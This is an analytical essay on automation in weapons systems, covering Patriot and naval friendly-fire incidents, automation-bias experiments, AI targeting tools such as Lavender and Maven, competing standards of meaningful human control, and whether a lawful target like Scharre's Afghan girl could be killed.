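### The British Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

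The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.

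If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had about a minute, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so a person seems to have approved this shot. Banning the automatic mode might therefore not have saved the Tornado, because the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against.

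### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before another missile was fired. They ordered units to put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their carrier when Patriot operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley says it was a false track created by radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found one of the F/A-18s where the missile should have been,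 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

If Hawley is right, the precaution made the accident possible by turning an order that crews would normally treat as preparation into an order to attack.

Other accounts differ from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a US Central Command summary saying that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. That could be an abbreviated description of the order Hawley quotes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Center for Naval Analyses finding that is harder to reconcile with his account, that an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. The public record does not settle whether somebody chose to fire without much thought or nobody chose to fire at all.

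Central Command's summary adds that two batteries reported the same missile, which made everyone more confident, perhaps mistakenly here too. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how Patriot radars close to one another could produce "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened near Karbala, the second report came from the same interference as the first and added almost no evidence that the missile was real.

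### How often did Patriot get it wrong?

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the clearest count. American Patriot units attacked 11 targets during the invasion, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. He includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery, damaging its radar, as AP reported at the time. No Patriot fired in that incident, so 18% is the better figure for how often Patriot units attacked the wrong target.

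The rate is very different when measured per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very small chance of confusing the two could produce accidents. The board also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage.

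Eleven engagements are too few to establish an error rate for future wars. They weren't independent of one another, but even if they had been, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Nobody can compare automatic with manual operation either, because the same month of war wasn't fought both ways. The Patriot cases do show that particular failures are possible, such as a launch that the officer in charge did not intend.

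### What Hawley concluded

Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what they had learned from their training and the Army's culture. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not cover this.

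Hawley thinks automation tends to increase the skill a crew needs, because the crew has to understand the machine well enough to know when it is wrong. Armies often expect the opposite. He writes in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. He recommends that crews practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the computer. But he is no longer sure what adequate training would be, since he thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

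He doesn't oppose all automatic firing, because he thinks people who insist on controlling every shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Under the Army's later rules, according to Brookings, crews may attack aircraft only in manual mode but typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Those rules might not have prevented either accident, because in both cases the computer had classified an aircraft as a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially in situations the crews had not trained for.

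### When the computer was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and matches weapons to targets. Aegis data correctly showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

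The Navy blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit. Ding thinks the displays mattered more. They did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings from different times. Someone may also have mistaken the shrinking distance for a falling altitude.

A third possibility is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number, the label it used to identify the aircraft, without alerting the crew. When they asked about the old number, it belonged to a Navy plane that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The computer would then have correctly reported a descent, but for the wrong aircraft.

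A supporter of autonomous weapons could reasonably cite the Vincennes as a disaster caused by human error. Software that used the altitude readings directly would not have classified a climbing aircraft as descending. But we don't know that it wouldn't have fired, because a climbing aircraft can still be hostile and software can also misidentify aircraft. Patriot's software later classified a friendly jet as a missile, and fear among the crew played no part in that error.

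### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

Another American cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired on two friendly jets over the Red Sea on 21 December 2024. One missile hit an F/A-18 just after its two crew members ejected. The other missed the second jet by one or two plane-lengths. This account comes from Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

The ship had arrived three days earlier to help defend a carrier against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its data link with other ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and its IFF had been faulty for weeks. But the crew believed that both were working and that every friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown". Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that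 those on duty did not clearly understand which identification functions worked.

Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the attack. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a weapon with more targets and no pause between shots could have done much more damage in that time.

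The published accounts describe human mistakes, with no mention of the ship firing automatically. Like most accidents on record, the case is therefore evidence about crews who depend on automated systems. In July 2026, a Russian drone apparently chose its own target in an attack in Zaporizhzhia, which is closer to what opponents of autonomous weapons fear.

Even the list of accidents is unreliable. After the Gettysburg incident, the American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the last accidental shootdown was by the Vincennes in 1988. That omits both Patriot accidents, unless the claim covers only shootdowns by Navy ships. Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley heard only anecdotes about several close calls in the 1991 war.

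### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which holds that some systems will have accidents no matter how careful their operators are. The parts of these complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next with little time to intervene. Preventing such accidents is difficult because tight coupling requires central control, since a small fault can spread before people have discussed it, while complexity requires decisions by those on the spot, who understand what is happening.

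Ding gives an example from 1979, when training data entered American missile-warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, a coincidence nobody could reasonably have predicted. The computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began to prepare its retaliation before people realised the mistake.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Researchers noticed that air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers had few serious accidents, even though their work was dangerous and complicated. They attributed this to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, regardless of rank, and studying small failures before they become large ones. Crews in such organisations stay wary even when everything seems to be going well.

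Hawley draws on both theories, calling the Patriot accidents normal accidents but also saying that Patriot units did not meet the standard of high-reliability organisations. The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory better, since it combined radar interference, an improvised precaution and an ambiguous order. The Tornado case fits it less well, because tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which makes the accident hard to call inevitable.

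The Gettysburg case looks like a failure of organisation. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes it to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. But the same document also gives a reason to doubt how long high reliability lasts in war. In May 2025, the carrier that the Gettysburg had been protecting lost a jet when a wire used to stop landing aircraft failed. Investigators found poor maintenance, too few staff and insufficient training on the kind of flight deck that high-reliability researchers had admired. Ding points out that much of their research concerned settings such as non-combat flying, where safety did not have to compete with fighting an enemy.

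Both theories are also hard to disprove. After nearly any accident, an investigator can find some complexity or some gap in the training.

### Flaws that date from the design stage

Ding argues that both theories start too late, after the armed forces have put a system into service. He focuses on what he calls the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it comment near the end. They can still find faults then, but fixing them may cost too much. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety are made at the concept stage.

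In the case of the Vincennes, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the technology, told Ding that he had pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused. They had some good reasons, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators, but Jaffe also recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

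Ding traces the Patriot accidents to the same method and adds a case in which the weapon failed to fire. In 1991, a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a timing error threw off Patriot's tracking. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers knew about it and had written a correction, but they had not made it a priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. Talking to a few crews might have corrected that assumption.

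His third case is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of a tanker in 2017. Ten sailors died. The crew were confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers on a new touch-screen system. Partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions, the captain had got used to running the system in a backup mode, which removed several safeguards. In high-reliability theory, experienced people's freedom to work around procedures is usually considered an advantage, but here it made the accident more likely. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

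For contrast, Ding examines the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

The accident cases are a good argument that designers should listen to operators early, but weaker evidence that the waterfall method causes accidents. Ding compares three disasters with one success, which lasted 17 days and involved scheduling flights rather than firing missiles. The waterfall method was typical of American military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. Measuring its effect would require comparing accident rates across many systems. Ding acknowledges that all the accidents had several overlapping causes, which makes it hard to say how much each cause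 mattered.

### Could automated weapons start a war by accident?

All these accidents involved one side's weapons. Scharre also worries about what happens when two opposing automated forces meet, which he compared in his Carnegie Council talk to a "flash crash" on the stock market. Trading programs buy and sell in milliseconds, and firms keep their methods secret from competitors, so nobody can predict how all the programs will interact. Sometimes they drive prices down before a person can react. Regulators therefore installed circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war" and points out that war has no regulator who can halt the fighting.

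Scharre considers a flash war "probably not that plausible" between physical weapons. He imagines a Chinese robot trying to seize an American underwater drone programmed to shoot if that happens. Chinese sailors did once take such a drone, and China returned it after a protest. The two machines might shoot at each other, but ships and drones move slowly enough for people to begin to react. In cyberspace, such an exchange could take milliseconds, and Scharre is more worried about automation there because the supply of food and fuel depends on the internet.

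The accident record partly supports him. When the Patriot radar locked on to the F-16 in 2003, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. No Patriot fired, and the incident went no further. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the Vincennes. A local accident becomes a war only if governments let it, and they usually have days to decide. But people on the spot have much less time. The Patriot crew had one minute and the Vincennes crew had four, and on the Gettysburg five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. A fleet of autonomous weapons could fight a small battle in that time, and a government would then have to respond to real losses.

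Competition could also shorten the time available. Scharre reports that Pentagon leaders wanted people to stay in control but said the United States might have to respond if rivals gained speed by removing them. He also describes a war game in which an officer from a smaller Middle Eastern country said he would fight a high-technology army by jamming all its communications. This was one officer's idea, not evidence about escalation. Jamming would also cut off the people who might order a halt, while any weapons that could operate without a link would carry on.

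Simulations with AI models have so far helped little with this question. In Drinkall's simulated crises, one model played every country, turn by turn, whereas a flash war would come from different programs, built in secret by rivals, reacting to each other at high speed. The models also chose their strikes on civilian targets from a ready-made list, and nobody knows how often they would have proposed such attacks unprompted.

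Each side could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons to pause them, but a force that pauses while its enemy keeps shooting may lose those weapons. A pause can also fail within one army. In 2003 the Patriot commanders put their launchers on standby, but according to Hawley, an officer who meant only to prepare to fire gave the order that launched the missile.

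## Does a human supervisor keep real control?

The officer whose order launched the Patriot missile was in the loop by any ordinary definition, but if Hawley is right, he never decided to fire. A person can be present at an attack, and even press the button, without making a real decision. The same problem can arise with software that only proposes targets. Such software falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because a human approves each attack, but that exemption makes little sense if the human approves whatever appears on the screen.

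### How supervision fails

Someone supervising a reliable weapon may wait months for a fault, and some supervisors miss the moment when they should step in. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied such lapses of vigilance in the 1940s, after radar operators on anti-submarine patrols had missed signals on their screens. He asked people to watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps of two steps at once. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

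Other supervisors pay attention but trust the machine too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (errors of omission). More accurate machines seem to make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

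A more accurate machine can be safer even if its operators are more complacent. Suppose one system proposes a wrong target in 10% of cases and its wary operators catch 90% of the mistakes, so they approve a wrong target in 1% of cases. Another system is wrong in 1% of cases and its complacent operators catch only 20% of the mistakes, so they approve a wrong target in 0.8% of cases. But if the enemy learns to deceive the second system and its error rate rises to 10%, the same complacent operators will approve a wrong target in 8% of cases.

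Supervisors may also have too little time to check targets. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who supervise armed drones while flying their own aircraft. If a drone's software rapidly lists targets for the pilot to choose from, the pilot may not notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat.

Finally, an alert, sceptical and unhurried person can still fail to correct a mistake if everything on the screen comes from the system that made it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had almost no other information. Shorter shifts may help with vigilance, and training may reduce automation bias, but a supervisor also needs a separate source of information to have grounds to disagree with the system.

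### Do people follow wrong advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source had either been extensively tested or was still in testing.

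Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who learn more come to understand its limits. The evidence for the most knowledgeable group is weak because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

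Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and many participants had little reason to trust their own answers. Even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25, focusing on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of rounds and the civilians in 18%. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a well-tested source as when it came from one still in testing.

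The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against 52% for the civilians. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers allowed for this, but the study can't show whether military training caused the gap. The study also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice from the machine, and nobody was tired or in danger.

Cadets and civilians apparently rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet their total of 1,592 civilian rounds is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580). If they counted all of those rounds, many of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start.

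### When people cannot check

Civilian participants deferred far more in a harder task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say which it had been. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423.

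Online participants were right 65% of the time at first, but only 41% of the time after the robot contradicted them. There were only two possible answers, so when the robot contradicted participants, it was right only if they had been wrong. If they had always switched to the robot's answer, their accuracy would have fallen to 35%, and they came close to doing that. They had all committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, so making operators decide first does not fully prevent them from deferring to the machine.

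At the other extreme, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which advice made no detectable difference. The 81 military cadets who took part watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software. The labels had no statistically significant effect, though a sample of 81 could miss a moderate one. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong.

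These results are consistent with each other if people's ability to check the advice matters most. The Australian cadets could see whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, and the West Point cadets had a guide to aircraft shapes, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The studies also differ in other ways, but *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI that explains its advice, found a similar pattern. Automation bias was weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field, and stronger among paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

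Moral judgements are harder to check than aircraft shapes. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. Thirty changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 28 of those changed again when they received the opposite advice. This is worrying for decisions about proportionality, where an officer has no reference picture to consult. However, the human adviser was as persuasive as the robot, so the cadets were not showing special deference to machines.

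An operator who can see the target clearly may therefore be a fairly good check on a weapon's software. But many military operators see only a symbol on a radar screen or a name on a list, so they are closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli AI system that identifies people in Gaza as suspected militants. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from anonymous testimony. In *Lavender*, an investigation for the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said that reviewers were often a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The magazine also reported an error rate of 10%, according to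 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

If this testimony is accurate, the check could not have caught most of the mistakes. At that error rate, 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked would be wrongly marked. Checking the sex of those 100 would remove any women but leave every man on the list.

The Israeli military confirms that its intelligence officers use AI, but says the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They also think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

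Even on that account, human control might have been limited. Commanders would have set the threshold for the machine to flag someone as a suspect, but a threshold does not ensure that anyone examines the evidence against a particular man. Israel is known to have used AI to help find targets. How carefully people reviewed those targets remains in dispute, and the military does not appear to have published records of how often its reviewers rejected a name.

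### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff to find targets and plan strikes. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in one Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026.

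That is one target every 86 seconds. But many teams worked in parallel, and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans always make the final decision. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

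On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed around 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials who said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The military's records still listed the building as a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

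Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warns that AI attracts blame even without evidence that anyone used it. Human approval did not prevent the mistake, whoever or whatever proposed the target. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor explains that a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the record. A slower campaign might have left more time for that comparison, though the note had gone unseen for years before the war.

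### What would make human control meaningful?

The British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted people to control each attack. In its early papers, the group asked that operators have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and why the system suggested it. It also asked that a person take a positive action to start the attack and that those responsible be accountable for the result.

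Horowitz and Scharre looked instead at how armed forces already use weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made effective control possible, and the operators have the training to exercise it.

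In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more abstract conditions for human control, which a system can meet without anyone monitoring it as it operates. The "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including its human parts, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people want to spare ambulances, the system must behave differently when an ambulance appears. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

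The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" may be hard to enforce. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's process for buying software, using a targeting system as an example. Managers must follow the department's policies on responsible AI, but the process has no fixed check, before development begins, that human oversight will work technically.

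Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think the word "control" is a mistake because it suggests that people must micromanage a machine of limited ability. They prefer mission command, in which commanders state their intent and the risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to work out the details. That trust depends on subordinates understanding what the commander wants. A lieutenant who discovers a school in the target area knows, without a new order, that the plan has to change. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can meet several of mission command's principles only in some contexts.

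### One battery, ten seconds

Suppose an air-defence battery protects an airfield. In its automatic mode, it fires at anything its computer classifies as a ballistic missile unless the operator stops it within ten seconds. The operator sees only a symbol, a speed and an altitude. The commander has closed the airspace, confirmed that no friendly aircraft are flying, and switched on the automatic mode for two hours. Engineers have tested the battery thoroughly, and the crew is well trained.

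| Standard | Does the battery meet it? |
|---|---|
| Article 36's original proposal | No, because nobody takes a positive action to start each attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, because the commander made an informed decision and the testing and training are good |
| Tracking and tracing | Yes, if the computer reliably tells missiles from aircraft and someone responsible understands its limits |
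| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Almost certainly, because the threat leaves little time for a person to respond |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, because the commander set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk |

The answer under Article 36's standard would change if the whole two hours counted as one attack, since switching on the automatic mode would then be the positive action. It might also change if the battery fired only when the operator pressed a button. But the operator would probably still lack adequate information, with ten seconds and only the computer's own classification to go on. Adding the button makes little difference under the other four standards.

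If the airspace reopens after an hour and nobody turns off the automatic mode, the battery fails Horowitz and Scharre's second condition, because the crew no longer knows enough to ensure that a shot is lawful. It also fails the tracking condition if the computer may mistake a descending airliner for a missile. Whether it satisfies the American phrase is unclear until somebody decides what is appropriate. The command standard depends on what risk the commander accepted, so a reckless commander who accepted a high risk might still meet it.

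The experiments support the accounts that put most weight on the decision to activate the weapon. An operator with ten seconds and no independent information is likely either to approve nearly everything or to reject targets almost at random. The commander who closed the airspace had time to think and a way to check. But the commander's knowledge was out of date after an hour at the airfield, and in a town that could happen in a minute.

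### Is the standard too vague to be law?

Critics say that "meaningful human control" is too vague for a legal rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, support the idea but concede that its supporters have not agreed on what it should require. An officer would struggle to follow a rule whose supporters disagree about how it applies to an ordinary air-defence battery. Partly for such reasons, governments in the CCW talks have moved to other wording.

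Supporters can reply that the laws of war already depend on vague words. Armies must take "feasible" precautions and consider "reasonably" foreseeable harm. Lawyers argue about these duties, but nobody proposes to abolish them for that reason.

This reply is only partly convincing. People who disagree about whether a precaution was feasible usually agree on which factors matter, such as the time available and the danger to the attacker's own troops. Accounts of meaningful human control differ on a more basic question: whether people must control each shot, the decision to activate the weapon, or the design of the whole system. Courts can apply a standard even if it is unclear how strict it is, but negotiators would first have to decide which of these the standard covers.

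Once they had done that, the remaining vagueness would be much like the vagueness of "feasible", and more detailed tests could reduce it. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force, proposes judging control by time, geography and discernment. Armies could also measure how well supervisors perform. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures to find out how many their screeners catch. An army could slip false targets into a system during exercises and count how many its supervisors reject. If the false targets came with the same information as real ones, the results would also show whether supervisors could tell them apart.

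## What does a soldier's conscience add to obeying the law?

A person who can stop an attack may do so because it is wrong, even when it is lawful and the software has identified the target correctly. Scharre's best-known example, told in *Army of None*, is from the spring of 2004, when his Army Ranger sniper team climbed a mountain overnight to look for Taliban fighters crossing Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. At dawn, a farmer spotted them. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the team, often glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised that the sound came from a radio and that she had been reporting their position. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived and a gunfight began.

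When the soldiers later discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks shooting her would have been legal, because the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and she was spotting for the enemy, but he has no doubt it would have been wrong. In his Carnegie Council talk, he said that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

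That conclusion follows only if the law allowed the soldiers to shoot her and a machine obeying the law would have had to shoot her.

### Was the girl a lawful target?

Scharre calls the girl a combatant, but if she was a lawful target at all, it was as a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Members of an armed force are lawful targets whatever they are doing, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015). A civilian is a lawful target only while taking part, so the girl would have been protected again once she was back in the village.

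In its 2009 guidance on direct participation, the ICRC sets three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
2. **Direct causation.** The act is likely to cause that harm in one step, or it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
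3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

The girl's reports seem to meet the first criterion, since the ICRC gives transmitting targeting information as an example. They probably meet the second too. The ICRC says a lookout in an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without them. Its experts also discussed a woman who kept peeking into a building to show attackers where troops were hiding, and thought that whether she took a direct part depended on how important her information was to the attack. The village already knew where the Rangers were, but the girl could tell the fighters whether they had moved.

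The third criterion concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind, so the ICRC accepts that even young children and people acting under coercion can lose their protection. It makes an exception for civilians who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a bomb. A five-year-old may understand that she has to say where the men are, but not that other men will then try to kill them. The exception is narrow, and whether it covers her is debatable.

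*Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article by a US Marine Corps lawyer, contrasts these criteria with the American approach of considering all the facts of a case together. Under that approach too, according to the Pentagon's manual, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities does not depend on age.

The evidence gives weaker support to Scharre's legal claim. The Rangers found the girl's behaviour suspicious, but they mistook the sound of her radio for whistling, and a child with goats might well stare at armed strangers. The ICRC says that attackers must presume a person is protected in case of doubt, and that the certainty they need depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. Given what the soldiers knew that morning, shooting her would probably have been unlawful.

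### Could they have stopped her another way?

Even if the soldiers had recognised the radio, they would have had an alternative. Scharre says his team decided that next time they might catch an approaching civilian and search for a radio.

The ICRC holds that even against a lawful target, attackers may use only as much force as they need. It gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who passes targeting information to an air force by phone. If the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to capture that civilian at no extra risk. The Rangers did not control the mountain, but catching a small child who was walking around them would not have been very dangerous.

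This part of the guidance was highly controversial. Some experts thought that attackers may kill only if capture is impossible, while others insisted that the laws of war contain no duty to capture. But none claimed that killing someone is lawful when there is manifestly no military need.

In an article republished by the Royal Society of Canada, the legal scholar René Provost argues for extra protection for child soldiers. He notes that treaties forbid armies to recruit children under 15 and protect those who are captured, but hardly address the time when a child is fighting. Provost proposes that the lawfulness of an attack should be in doubt whenever the target is a child, and that attackers should have to use the least harmful means available. Soldiers could still shoot a child who ran at them firing a rifle, but they would need a very good reason to kill a uniformed child soldier whom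 a drone had spotted asleep against a tree. This is an interpretation of the law that other lawyers could reject.

Judges at the International Criminal Court took a similar approach in a case about sexual violence against child soldiers, holding that belonging to an armed group does not by itself prove that a child under 15 is taking part in hostilities, according to Opinio Juris' *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?* (2016). That ruling would not have settled the girl's case, which depends on what she did.

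So the killing was not as clearly legal as Scharre says. His broader point still holds, because the sleeping child soldier illustrates it better. On a conventional reading of the law, that child is a member of an armed force and a lawful target even while asleep, but many people would still think it wrong to kill him.

### Permission is not an order

The laws of war limit attacks and generally do not require them, contrary to Scharre's other assumption that a law-abiding machine would have had to fire. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, for example, would not have fired unless a separate rule required the attack. Scharre is more careful in *Army of None* than in the talk, writing that the machine would have attacked the girl if someone had programmed it to kill lawful enemy combatants.

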